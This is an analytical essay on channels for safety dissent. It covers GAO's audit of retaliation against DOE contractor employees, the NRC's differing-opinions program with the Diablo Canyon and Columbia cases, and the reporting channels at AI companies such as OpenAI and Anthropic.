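The auditors read the safety culture assessments that DOE and its contractors carried out after the Hanford dispute. They visited Hanford, Los Alamos and Savannah River and interviewed employee concerns staff from DOE and ten contractors. They sent questions to DOE's employee concerns managers at its ten largest sites, and analyzed 87 retaliation complaints that employees at ten large sites filed under Part 708 in fiscal years 2009 through 2014.

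GAO chose the sites mainly for their size, so it warned that the results might not apply to other sites. The complaint files also leave out anyone who was too frightened to complain, which is a more basic limit. GAO described the DPO process in an appendix but did not evaluate it, and none of the six recommendations concerned it.

### Surveys by outsiders and by contractors

After the DNFSB criticized the safety culture at Hanford's waste plant in 2011, DOE set out to learn whether other sites had the same problem.

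DOE's independent oversight office used surveys at five sites, and outside experts ran and analyzed them. Response rates ranged from 62 to 92 percent. In four of the surveys, 60 to 70 percent of contractor respondents agreed that "management does not tolerate retaliation of any kind for raising concerns". GAO pointed out that 30 to 40 percent did not agree, though some of them may have been unsure.

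The same oversight office later found that much of the self-assessment work by DOE organizations and contractors at 12 sites was poor. People with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires. Some questions asked about two things at once. Some employees had to log in past a standard notice that their activity might be monitored before answering questions about fear of reprisal. One organization thought a 25 percent response rate was good. Several reports played down comments about retaliation in their summaries, the part senior managers were most likely to read.

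The oversight office advised caution about drawing firm conclusions from the self-assessments. Three months later, DOE left that advice out of its consolidated report and credited the self-assessments with "valuable insights".

Other surveys at Hanford and Savannah River had response rates as low as about 5 percent. In one at Savannah River, 18 of 97 employees answered. Responses dropped off within hours, after someone asked whether the electronic folder storing the answers would protect anonymity. At Hanford in 2012, DOE had to abandon its first attempt at a survey because the answers could be linked to the people who gave them. When DOE tried again, a contractor employee who had helped design the survey heard that some managers were pressing staff for favorable answers. The consultant then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect the people who wrote them, and gave DOE a summary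 officials didn't find very useful.

DOE had also not defined what counted as a good survey result. The contractor building Hanford's waste plant was pleased when 63 to 74 percent of respondents said they could raise concerns without fear of the consequences. In 2014, DOE's independent reviewers found that 72 to 80 percent of the contractor's employees agreed that management didn't tolerate retaliation, but marked the area as "in need of attention". The two questions differ, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but a manager could have read either set as good news. In 2015, the reviewers accidentally reversed the meaning of the retaliation question, so they could not properly compare the answers with the previous year's.

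GAO wanted an independent third party to design and run the surveys at every site. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* quotes Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the review, objecting to DOE letting contractors "self-assess how open their environment is". DOE's oversight officials thought contractors would get better at self-assessment with practice. Practice may have improved the questionnaires, but contractors would still have had a stake in the answers.

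### Concerns sent back to the contractor

Employees who take a concern to DOE's office instead of the company's often do so because they distrust the company. Over six years, DOE's concerns manager at one of the ten sites transferred 14 percent of concerns to contractor organizations and referred another 26 percent. At another site, the manager rarely sent contractors more than one a year. The usual reason for sending a concern was that the contractor's office was better suited to investigate. The sites may have received different kinds of concerns, but the wide gap suggests that the chance of a concern being sent to the contractor depended a lot on who handled it. The rules at the time did not require DOE to ask employees, or even tell them, before sending their concerns.

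The contractors' offices also had conflicts of interest. Some were part of human resources, which handles layoffs, or the legal department, which defends the company in retaliation lawsuits.

At Hanford, the manager of a contractor's employee concerns program investigated an employee of an affiliated company on behalf of management. The employee had raised safety concerns about the waste plant and later sought whistleblower protection. The manager told GAO that he couldn't recall the exact reason for the investigation, but that it was not a response to an employee concern. He and the company's lawyer saw no conflict of interest because he and the employee worked for different companies. GAO did not say that the investigation was retaliation, but a coworker who heard about it would have had good reason to avoid the concerns office.

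### Retaliation complaints and penalties

Employees were at a disadvantage in Part 708 cases. In a random sample of 30 files, 22 employees appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had prepared the contractor's response in 26. DOE dismissed one woman's complaint as too vague. When she gave more detail on appeal, DOE treated it as a change in her story and rejected the appeal.

Another employee alleged that a contractor was allowing changes to classified nuclear weapons drawings without an approved change notice. DOE's hearings office dismissed his complaint, ruling that his allegations, even if true, did not support a plausible claim that he had made a protected disclosure. The OIG later found that his allegation about the drawings was true.

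DOE rarely penalized contractors for retaliation. In 20 years it had issued two violation notices, in 2005 and 2008, and one warning letter, in 2004. Both notices concerned nuclear safety. In 2013 DOE decided that it lacked the authority to issue such notices, because it had never put the underlying policy through formal rulemaking.

Two notices in 20 years sounds very low, but DOE didn't have the number of proven cases needed to judge it. It had not routinely asked the Department of Labor for its cases, and it did not track settlements. A settlement like Tamosaitis's, in which the company admitted no wrongdoing, could leave the enforcement office with nothing to act on. Contractors could voluntarily report their own violations to DOE, but they had reported retaliation only three times. All three reports came from Savannah River, and at least two began with concerns that employees had brought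 to the same program manager, evidently Sandra Black.

GAO also looked for what DOE calls a chilled work environment, where people hold back concerns because they fear reprisal. Every DOE concerns manager GAO interviewed on the subject knew of a contractor that had created one. In October 2015 a small subcontractor told DOE's concerns office that pressure to meet construction milestones was putting schedule ahead of safety. A federal investigator agreed and wrote to the prime contractor, and the subcontractor lost its contract the day after the letter arrived.

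### The six recommendations in 2026

GAO keeps a public record of what happens to its recommendations. Ten years on, GAO counts four of the six as implemented:

| What GAO asked DOE to do | DOE's reply in 2016 | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an independent third party regularly measure whether contractor employees are willing to raise concerns | Agreed | Open, partially addressed |
| Revise the ECP order to protect the independence of contractor programs and clarify referrals and transfers | Agreed | Closed as implemented |
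| Evaluate the newer whistleblower law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, then a four-year pilot | Disagreed | Closed, not implemented |
| Speed up a rule making retaliation over nuclear safety a violation | Agreed | Closed as implemented |
| Collect information on proven retaliation and act on it | Agreed, but considered it done | Closed as implemented |
| Define what counts as evidence of a chilled work environment and how to hold contractors accountable | Agreed | Closed as implemented |

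DOE amended its nuclear safety regulations in January 2017, although in 2016 it had not expected even to propose a rule before December 2017. Its enforcement office must now also review Department of Labor complaints and court decisions every quarter.

GAO's closure of the recommendation on chilled work environments is less convincing. DOE revised its safety management policy in January 2018 to say that employees should feel free to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The steps for holding contractors accountable, such as contract clauses and incident reviews, already existed. In 2016, contracting officers had told the auditors that they could hold a contractor accountable if they had enough evidence. GAO's explanation does not describe what would count as evidence, and the new wording does not seem to help the officers decide when they have enough.

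DOE at first refused to evaluate the pilot, saying it couldn't evaluate its own inspector general. GAO replied that DOE, not the inspector general, had to put the new protection into contracts. In 2016 none of the five Hanford contractors GAO examined had adopted it. By March 2021, after Congress had made the law permanent, DOE had completed three of the four parts of the evaluation, but it never worked out which contractors had left the protection out and why.

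The recommendation on independent surveys is still open. The Office of Enterprise Assessments has spent several years reviewing how well contractors design their safety culture surveys and interpret the answers, and has found significant room for improvement. It finished the last of these reviews in fiscal year 2025 and planned to publish the lessons in 2026, but the report does not appear to have come out by early December.

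The reviews should lead to better questionnaires. But GAO had asked for an outside party to run the surveys, and most of this work consists of checking surveys that the contractors run themselves. GAO has still indicated that the lessons report may be enough to close the recommendation, in which case DOE will have done less than GAO originally asked.

Carpenter had expected this. When the audit came out, he said reforms that relied on DOE to reform itself had quickly ended up in the garbage (Hanford Challenge, 2016). He wanted Congress to add punitive damages for retaliation and let employees go straight to a jury trial. The record since then partly supports him, because DOE acted fastest where it could write a rule or a procedure and has been much slower to let outsiders measure how its contractors' employees feel.

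### The 2023 inspection of the ECP

Seven years after the GAO audit, the DOE Office of Inspector General checked whether DOE was following its 2019 order on the ECP. The review covered January 2019 to May 2022. The inspectors interviewed officials, examined the program's database and surveyed concerns managers, of whom 65 responded (35 federal and 30 contractor).

Twelve managers said they did not have an approved program, more than three years after the order took effect. Seven had not done the self-assessment that was due within a year of approval. One program office used a single plan for ten national laboratories in different states, although the order allows sites to share a program only if they are reasonably close together. The ECP Director had not visited any sites to help managers set up their programs, because DOE did not consider the visits essential during the pandemic. She held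 monthly calls with managers and gave informal training on them, but the formal training the order required did not exist.

A report on trends and the program's effectiveness was also missing. An official in the health and safety office, where the Director works, told the inspectors that nobody had completed one for about ten years. Without it, a field manager who received a run of similar complaints could not easily find out whether other sites were receiving them too.

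No office accepted responsibility for oversight. The health and safety office had written the order but said the heads of the program and field offices, who appoint the local managers, were responsible for overseeing the program. The Director, however, had told the local managers that she was responsible for making sure all sites complied. The order was vague enough to make both positions plausible.

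The inspectors also found that the Office of Enterprise Assessments had never assessed the program's overall effectiveness, though the order called for such assessments "as appropriate". The office had covered the ECP in some broader reviews, and it told the inspectors it would consider a standalone assessment in fiscal year 2024 or 2025.

GAO closed its recommendation on the independence of the concerns programs partly because Enterprise Assessments independently investigates safety concerns. Another reason was that the health and safety office periodically reviews contractor programs against an internal checklist, which covers whether they are separate from line management, human resources and the lawyers. However, the OIG had found that Enterprise Assessments had not evaluated the program as a whole, and that the health and safety office denied being responsible for overseeing it.

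The two accounts do not strictly contradict each other. An office can investigate individual hazards well without asking whether employees trust the program for reporting them. GAO also relied on information that DOE provided in July 2023 and September 2024, so the health and safety office may have begun its reviews after the period that the OIG inspected. But GAO had asked for criteria to judge both the effectiveness and the independence of contractor programs, and it said little about effectiveness when it explained why it closed the recommendation. The closure would have been more reassuring if GAO had waited for Enterprise Assessments to do the standalone review.

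That review does not appear to have taken place. GAO reports that Enterprise Assessments did 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal year 2025, in addition to its survey work, but does not mention an assessment of the ECP. DOE had promised only to consider the review, so it may have decided against it.

DOE does not seem to have revised the 2019 version of the order, even during the August 2026 overhaul, when it could easily have done so. Managers had agreed to revise it, but they committed only to having the ECP Director recommend putting the oversight duties into a single section. They also told the OIG that a first activity report, for fiscal year 2022, was in draft. It is unclear whether DOE ever released it.

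### The UCOR ruling

The most recent finding of retaliation against a DOE contractor came from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), a federal agency outside the department that enforces the law on union activity and other group action by private-sector workers. On October 29, 2026, an NLRB administrative law judge ruled against UCOR, the Oak Ridge cleanup contractor.

Bureaucracy Times' *DOE Celebrated Its Nuclear Cleanup Contractor's Safety Record* (2026) gives the fullest account of the 54-page decision. It reports that Judge Christal Key found UCOR had unlawfully disciplined, transferred, suspended and eventually fired employees who challenged management. Most of the events took place between October 2022 and April 2023.

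One of the employees was Patricia Sexton, who operated heavy equipment at the site's landfills. At a meeting with UCOR's president on October 25, 2022, she complained that there was no water truck available to keep the dust down. She also criticized the company's safety observation cards, on which workers were encouraged to write down hazards for later review. Sexton said some hazards couldn't wait for the next review. She said she would keep working safely but would stop filling in the voluntary cards if managers didn't fix the problems.

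Two days later UCOR gave her a last-chance written warning for refusing to follow safety protocols. It had not interviewed her first, and she had never been disciplined before. The judge found the warning unlawful because Sexton had engaged in "protected concerted activity", which broadly means employees acting together over their working conditions.

Under this law, unlike the whistleblower laws that Tamosaitis and Black used, Sexton only had to show that she and her coworkers were raising shared problems at work. She did not have to show that she reasonably believed the dust was a serious danger or that anyone had broken a rule. The law would be less useful to an engineer raising a technical concern alone, and it generally doesn't protect supervisors, so it would probably not have helped Tamosaitis or Busche.

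The ruling isn't final. The NLRB docket, *United Cleanup Oak Ridge LLC*, lists the case as open and shows that it was transferred to the Board in Washington on the day of the decision. According to NLRB's *Administrative Law Judge Decisions*, a judge issues a recommended order, which becomes the Board's order if nobody files objections. The judge did not find that UCOR had falsified safety records or mishandled radioactive material.

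The case was also slow. Employees filed a related charge in December 2022, the NLRB did not issue a consolidated complaint until June 2025, and the ruling came four years after Sexton's meeting. Nine days before the ruling, DOE praised UCOR for more than 1.3 million safe work hours in fiscal year 2026. The praise and the ruling could both be accurate, since a company can have few injuries in one year and have punished people for complaining in another.

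DOE's enforcement office might miss the case in its quarterly reviews, because the NLRB is neither the Department of Labor nor a court. In its original recommendation, GAO also asked DOE to collect information from "other sources."

### How to tell whether a channel works

UCOR seems to have treated Sexton's refusal to fill in more cards as a safety problem, but she was complaining that the cards weren't getting hazards fixed. Anyone who judges a channel by how many concerns it receives could likewise overlook whether those concerns get resolved.

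GAO came across two sites where the number of concerns filed would have been misleading. At one, a contractor used the Freedom of Information Act to get records of an employee's dealings with DOE's concerns office, then warned its staff at an all-hands meeting not to use that office. The number of concerns from its employees fell substantially, which could easily be mistaken for a decline in problems. DOE's concerns manager there watched for such drops but said that site managers did not always help him investigate them. Speaking of his own program, he told GAO, "if I had a concern, I would not use it."

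At Savannah River, more concerns reached DOE after SRNS fired Black, because employees no longer trusted the company's program. Fear therefore lowered the count in one place and raised it in another. A rise can also mean more hazards, or that people have started to trust the office, so the cause can't be determined from the count alone.

Closing times have a similar weakness. Slow cases are a problem, but judging an office on speed gives its manager a reason to close concerns before anyone has fixed the hazard, as Black said her managers wanted her to do.

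A better measure is the share of people with a concern who raised it. Suppose one site logs 50 concerns in a year and another logs 10. If surveys suggest that 500 people at the first site had a serious concern and only 12 at the second, the second site's reporting channel is working far better. The surveys would have to ask whether people had a concern in the past year, whether they told anyone, and what happened next.

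In the 2018 survey at SRNS, 27 percent of employees responded, and 19 percent of those said they would not use the concerns program. Depending on how many of the nonrespondents would have used it, the share of the whole workforce unwilling to do so was between 5 and 78 percent. The true figure was probably well inside that range, but the survey alone can't show where. With an 85 percent response rate and the same answers, the range would have been 16 to 31 percent, which is narrow enough to be useful.

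Surveys measure what people expect to happen to them, so DOE should also check what does happen. Contractors have the personnel records needed to compare the pay, appraisals and departures of people who raised concerns with those of similar coworkers over the two years after the concern was raised. An outside body would have to do the comparison under strict confidentiality, since it would need the names. The comparison would miss anyone who filed anonymously, and small sites would have too few cases for firm conclusions. But it could detect retaliation that never becomes a legal complaint, including cases that end in a settlement.

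The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial nuclear plants, tracks allegations of retaliation even when it can't substantiate them. Its officials told GAO that an unproven allegation discourages coworkers from raising concerns almost as much as a proven one. If the NRC concludes that people at a plant are afraid to speak up, it can send the company a letter asking what it plans to do. The letter is public so that workers know about it too.

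Auditors can also work backwards from failures. After an accident or a serious inspection finding, they could ask who knew about the problem beforehand, whether those people had reported it, and where the report went. Few other methods would detect unreported concerns. Auditors could also revisit substantiated concerns after six months to see whether the repair had lasted. That would have been a useful check on the Hanford alarms that people still couldn't hear two years after inspectors reported the problem.

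Reviews of technical disputes should also test whether the decision was right, since an employee may be treated well and promptly given a wrong answer. Reviewers could recheck DPO decisions after five or ten years to see how often later tests or events supported the person who filed. The 2006 manual's requirement to keep the records for 75 years would have made that easy, but DOE doesn't seem to have published any such review before it cancelled the process.

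## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing opinions program

The NRC has had its own DPO program for more than 25 years. It is open mostly to federal employees, such as inspectors and engineers, who think the agency has made a mistake about a commercial reactor. Reactor workers take their concerns to a separate allegations program. The NRC also publishes some of its case files, which DOE has never done, so outsiders can read what a filer objected to and how a panel answered.

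The comparison is limited because DOE owns the buildings its engineers argue about and pays for any redesign, while a reactor's owner usually pays for the repair when the NRC admits a mistake about the reactor. That should make it easier for the NRC to concede a technical point, although its managers still have to admit that they approved something they shouldn't have.

### Where the rules differ from DOE's

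The rules are in Management Directive 10.159, which the NRC (2023) last revised in July 2023. The agency sped up the program in March 2026 but does not appear to have published a new version of the directive. These are the main differences on paper:

| | DOE order (2011) | NRC directive (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Technical issues of environment, safety or health | Technical, legal, policy or administrative positions related to the NRC's mission |
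| Likely harm | Reasonable probability of a significant impact | No minimum |
| Confidential filing | No | Yes, through a manager who files for the employee |
| Panel | One or more members, with a nominee of the filer "where practicable" | Normally three, including one from the filer's list |
| Panel's report | No right for the filer to see it | Copy to the filer |
| Overruling the panel | Only with the Under Secretary's agreement | At the decision-maker's discretion |
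| Time to a decision | 90 working days | Goal of 135 business days |
| Further time for an appeal | 80 working days | Goal of 92 business days |

The wider scope allows filings from people whom DOE would have turned away. For example, an NRC lawyer who thinks the agency has misread a statute can file unless she is representing the agency in that dispute. The position she objects to must be final and stated in a signed and dated document.

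An employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned DPO to a manager or to the official who runs the program. That person files it and carries messages between her and the expert panel. The records could still be released under the Freedom of Information Act, but the arrangement lets the panel question a filer without knowing who she is, which DOE's order treated as impossible.

The NRC panel must also meet the filer, write a short summary of the issues, and send it to her for comment and agreement. The panel then reviews only the issues in that summary. This step takes little effort and makes it much harder for the panel to answer a question the filer didn't ask.

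The NRC's rules on who decides a differing opinion are weaker than DOE's. The head of the office or region that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, normally makes the decision and can reject the panel's advice without anyone else's signature. Appeals go to the executive director for operations, the agency's most senior staff official, or to the commissioners if the office reports directly to them. Neither the executive director nor the commissioners have to appoint a new panel, and contractors can't appeal.

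When a case closes, the program manager asks the filer whether she wants the file made public. If she does, the official who decided the case has the final say over which parts to release, so an official who ruled against her can withhold the reasons. Some files that make the agency look bad have still been released.

### Objecting to a draft

The DPO program covers only settled positions. An employee who disagrees with a draft can use the NRC's non-concurrence process to object in writing while the staff are still reviewing the document. If the NRC rejects the objection, the employee can file a DPO on the same point once the agency issues the document.

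An objection at this stage is easier to act on, and senior people may see it before they decide. In a recent paper for the commissioners on cutting back routine inspections, for example, NRC staff proposed changing the test that inspectors use to decide whether a problem at a reactor is more than minor. The staff noted that a colleague had filed a non-concurrence about the change, so the commissioners could see that someone disagreed. According to *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the Commission approved what appears to be the same proposal on March 25, 2026.

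### Earthquakes at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the California coast, where he worked every day. In 2008 scientists discovered the Shoreline fault, which runs less than a mile from the plant. The owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), estimated in a 2011 report to the NRC that this fault and two others nearby could shake the reactors with peak accelerations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object.

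The plant's original design assumed ground shaking of at most 0.4 g. In the 1970s, after geologists found the larger Hosgri fault offshore, PG&E also analyzed the plant for 0.75 g, but with some less cautious assumptions about how structures respond to shaking. PG&E compared the new estimates with the 0.75 g analysis and concluded that the plant could withstand the shaking. Peck thought the license required PG&E to compare them with the 0.4 g limit, using the stricter assumptions, and that the plant failed this test.

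He filed a non-concurrence on an inspection report in 2012 and a DPO in 2013. He argued that the reactors should not run until PG&E had shown that they met the license or the NRC had amended it.

The panel disagreed with Peck. It accepted the Hosgri analysis as the right comparison and found no significant safety problem, because none of the three faults would shake the plant harder than the earthquake PG&E had already analyzed. The NRC rejected the DPO in 2014 and turned down his appeal that September, and the reactors kept running. PG&E did carry out a new study of the earthquake hazard, but the NRC had asked every reactor owner for one after the 2011 Fukushima accident.

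Peck asked whether the plant complied with its license, while the panel relied heavily on whether the plant would survive an earthquake. A plant can be strong enough to survive one while its owner is still violating the license. The panel's answer is more reassuring to people who live nearby. But if a regulator can switch standards when new evidence arrives, the license is less binding than it appears, and Peck was right to want the decision to switch made openly.

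Publication also lets outsiders see that the two sides mostly agreed about the size of the earthquakes and disagreed about which analysis counted. For the mixing dispute at Hanford, nobody published a comparable account with Tamosaitis's objections beside the project's answers.

### A waste shipment from Columbia

The DPO about the Columbia Generating Station, a reactor near Hanford, went better for the filer. The plant's operator, Energy Northwest, had shipped a container of radioactive waste that gave off more radiation than the Department of Transportation allows. The NRC rated this a "White" finding, meaning low to moderate safety significance. Inspectors then had to check whether the company understood and had addressed the causes, and they concluded in a report dated January 30, 2018, that it had.

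The filer argued, point by point, that the report did not support this conclusion. The NRC panel interviewed 12 people at the agency and largely agreed with the filer. It substantiated 11 of the filer's last 13 numbered objections, which covered earlier incidents, the extent of the problem and the repairs.

Its reasoning had three main parts:

- **The company had defined the problem too narrowly.** It treated the problem as one container that was over the limit for the length of one trip. But its own audits had found weaknesses in waste shipping over the previous two years, and earlier fixes had not worked.
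- **The company had named only one root cause.** It blamed a lack of "organizational alignment" among managers. Staff in the NRC's regional office told the panel that the company's procedures pushed it toward a single cause, although inaccurate radiation surveys and poor procedures had also contributed.
- **The inspectors had relied on conversations that they didn't write down.** People told the panel that the company's written analysis was grossly inadequate. The inspectors had accepted it anyway because company staff had filled the gaps verbally, and their report gave readers no sign of this.

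The last point is the most serious because, if the written analysis was wrong and nobody corrected it, later inspectors would have had no reliable baseline for checking the plant. The panel noted that a separate team inspecting security at the plant had encountered a similar problem and got the company to rewrite its analysis.

The panel rejected some objections. For example, it thought the company had checked enough other departments for the same weakness. It also did not substantiate a suggestion of deliberate misconduct, which it attributed to poor wording in the inspection report.

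It recommended that the NRC either reopen the finding or revise the report to explain why the inspectors had accepted a poor analysis. Reopening the finding would have sent inspectors back to the company, while revising the report would have changed only the NRC's paperwork. It is unclear which option, if either, the agency chose.

Even so, an employee concerns office would have struggled to do what the panel did, which required knowing what a good root cause analysis looks like and getting inspectors to admit that they had accepted a bad one. Working alone, the filer could have pointed out the gaps in the report but probably couldn't have shown what had filled them.

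### How often people file, and how often they win

The NRC told Congress in a 2025 report that employees and contractors had submitted 63 DPOs since 2008, or between three and four a year. They appealed 25 of the decisions, and one appeal changed the outcome.

The figures don't include how many filers won at the first decision. At most 38 cases ended without an appeal, and these were not necessarily all wins. Some filers may have been contractors, who couldn't appeal, and others may have withdrawn or given up. In two out of five cases, the filer was dissatisfied enough to appeal.

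The NRC took the single successful appeal as evidence that appeals aren't worth the resources they take. The 4 percent success rate could mean that nearly all the first decisions were sound, or that the executive director tends to back the office heads who report to him, especially since he doesn't have to consult a new panel. An independent expert would have to reread a sample of the 24 failed appeals to distinguish between these explanations. The value of the successful appeal also depends on its subject, since preventing one accident would justify many failed appeals.

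The NRC has been slow to resolve cases. In 2004 its limit was 120 days, which complex cases could exceed with approval (NRC, 2004). By 2023 the goal had grown to 135 business days, or 27 weeks, and the agency did not always meet it. Non-concurrences took 59 business days on average. An appeal could extend a DPO to 227 business days, about 45 weeks, which is 11 weeks longer than DOE's schedule allowed.

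The NRC has also looked into whether filing harms careers. The 2023 directive was partly a response to a June 2018 study of reprisal and its chilling effect at the agency, and to the inspector general's surveys of safety culture. That is good evidence that the agency took fear of reprisal seriously, but it doesn't show how often filers faced reprisal.

To discourage reprisal, the directive barred managers from counting a filing against an employee in a performance appraisal. The inspector general also agreed to make reasonable efforts to supply the number of reprisal allegations, investigations and substantiated cases, without names. DOE's order had no such arrangement. With only a few filers a year, though, even one or two substantiated cases would be a high rate, and the counts would miss most harm to careers, which is too subtle to produce a complaint.

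### The faster process of 2026

A new law and an executive order pushed the NRC to speed up. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, meant to help new reactors get built, required the agency to make the effect of a differing opinion on its schedules proportionate to the safety significance of the issue. In May 2025 an executive order called for wider reform of the agency.

Under its 2025 plan, the NRC would have decided non-concurrences within 20 days and DPOs within 30. The version it introduced on March 6, 2026 is faster, with targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for DPOs, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that staff use the two processes ten times a year or fewer and that many of the issues are "not all that safety significant."

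Some of the time savings seem to come from good management. People assigned to a case now work on it full time until they finish, instead of on top of their normal jobs. The NRC also checks whether it has already settled the same question. In a trial on two non-concurrences, the new process took an average of 7.5 business days, but that is a very small sample, and neither case was a DPO.

A DPO panel formerly had 75 business days for its report alone. Now the whole case, including screening and the decision, should take at most 21. A panel could perhaps do the Columbia review in that time if its members worked on nothing else. Checking a disputed earthquake calculation that quickly seems much less feasible.

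The larger change is the screening tool, which rates each issue by safety significance. Under the 2025 plan, the NRC would document low-rated issues and close them without further action. It would send high-rated issues to other processes, such as the one for urgent safety problems, and give only medium-rated issues a separate further review.

Twenty-seven weeks of experts' time is too much for a trivial issue, but the two sides often disagree about how significant an issue is. NRC managers thought Peck's concern was minor because the plant could withstand 0.75 g. A screener who accepted that view could have closed his DPO before any panel looked at whether 0.75 g was the right comparison. A screener might also have closed the Columbia DPO, because on its face it was a complaint about an inspection report on a problem of low to moderate significance.

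Under the 2023 rules, filers rated the safety significance of their own issue as high, medium or low. The NRC could keep that question on the form and send a case to a short panel whenever the filer's rating is higher than the tool's. This would add work in only a few cases a year.

The 2025 plan probably also abolished appeals, since Nuclear News doesn't mention them in its account of the new process. If so, a filer whose issue gets a low rating cannot ask anyone above the screener to review it within the program, though she can still go to the inspector general or Congress.

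Former officials had recommended milder changes. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, reported on a closed workshop held in June 2025 by their organization, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which favors faster licensing of new reactors. The participants, who included several former commissioners, thought the DPO process was critical to the agency's safety culture. They wanted quicker decisions, more ways to settle disputes early, and responses scaled to safety significance, but they did not list ending appeals among their recommendations. Most had been senior managers at the NRC, and only one was listed as a former engineer, so the group was unlikely to be biased toward dissenters.

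The program is changing while the NRC has fewer employees and more for them to disagree about. In June 2025 the NRC projected that 291 employees, about 10.8 percent of its staff, would leave that fiscal year. It finished a reorganization in June 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). It is also revising 47 regulations, and one proposed revision would drop the rule that companies must keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable.

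Murray and Kaptur, who later questioned DOE's overhaul, wrote to the NRC's chairman about these reforms on September 18, 2026. They asked the chairman to provide, within 15 days, every non-concurrence and DPO that employees had filed about the reforms, with the managers' responses (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). Congress can request these files because the NRC still has a process that produces them. Any DOE employees who objected to their own department's overhaul in August had no DPO process left for recording their objections.

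## Channels for AI-risk dissent that exist now

People who build AI systems can disagree with their managers about a danger, much as nuclear engineers do. Suppose a biologist at an AI company helps test whether a new model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, and the company's report rates the risk as low. She thinks the test missed the most useful kind of help because it consisted of textbook questions and didn't require the model to work out why an experiment had failed. Nobody has lied or broken an obvious rule. Her complaint is an example of AI-risk dissent, a reasoned objection by someone working on an AI system to a judgment about its dangers or safeguards.

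In late 2026, an AI company employee who thinks a test was inadequate may be able to take her concern to her company's own channel, to California's attorney general or to the European Union's AI regulator. If she worked at a DOE laboratory, she could use the Employee Concerns Program (ECP). None of these bodies has to decide whether the test was good enough.

### What the developers offer

Much of the pressure for these channels dates from 2024. That year, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing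 their concerns.

OpenAI now has the most detailed public policy of the leading developers, and issued the latest version on January 12 (OpenAI, 2026). Employees, interns and anyone else who provides services to the company can use it, but former employees can't unless EU law requires the company to include them.

OpenAI separates misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, from AI safety concerns, which it defines as any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include weak safeguards against known misuse, gaps in testing, and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. The biologist's objection would easily qualify as an AI safety concern.

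OpenAI prefers that employees raise concerns in ordinary discussions first, but they can go to the Compliance team at any time. They can also use the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024. Compliance staff run the line and can send questions to the person reporting without learning the person's identity. The anonymity is an advantage over DOE's DPO process, which requires employees to sign their names.

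What happens next depends on which kind of report it is:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Question for the staff | Did someone break the law or a company policy? | Did the right people make the decision, with enough information? |
| Method | An investigator gathers documents and interviews people | Compliance reviews the concern with subject experts |
| Conflict-of-interest check | Before anyone takes the case | None described |
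| Time limits | Acknowledgment within 2 business days and an update within 30 days, in most cases | None stated |
| Check for retaliation afterward | 30 to 45 days after closing, for some kinds of case | None described |

OpenAI tells staff that its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the appropriate people have already made the decision or are making it, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee therefore sees the biologist's objection only if someone in the company decides to send it there.

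If the managers who approved the test had all the data and had listened to the filer, Compliance could close the case even if the test was bad. A reasonable argument for this is that Compliance staff aren't biologists, and a company that reopened every disputed judgment would get little done. But the experts Compliance consults could be the people who designed the test, and OpenAI doesn't promise the filer a written answer to her argument.

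She is also free to report to government bodies, including Congress and the California attorney general, without telling OpenAI. The same policy does not list independent scientists, and it classifies unauthorized disclosure of confidential information to third parties as misconduct. She could safely describe the test to the attorney general, but might be disciplined for showing it to a university biologist who could say whether she was right.

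In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, which led to a public dispute over how far its employees may go in talking to outside experts. The company cited a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

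In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave the company's oversight bodies their account of the firings. They wrote that their contacts with outside organizations had followed the norms of the time, and that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Outsiders can't easily tell whose account of the firings is right. The letter doesn't mention the Integrity Line, so the case shows little about how well the line works, though it may well affect how many people trust it.

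The three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators, including METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is unclear whether an employee could ask these evaluators to look at a disputed test.

Anthropic's arrangement is narrower as written. Its *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three channels for employees: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's commitments on catastrophic risks.

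The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which advises people inside AI companies, examined Anthropic's published rules for the anonymous channel. Anthropic wrote the rules for employees and board members, but they also seem to cover research partners and organizations that evaluate its models. Reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting service, to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. AIWI stresses that these rules are not a complete whistleblowing policy, because other misconduct comes under rules that Anthropic had not published.

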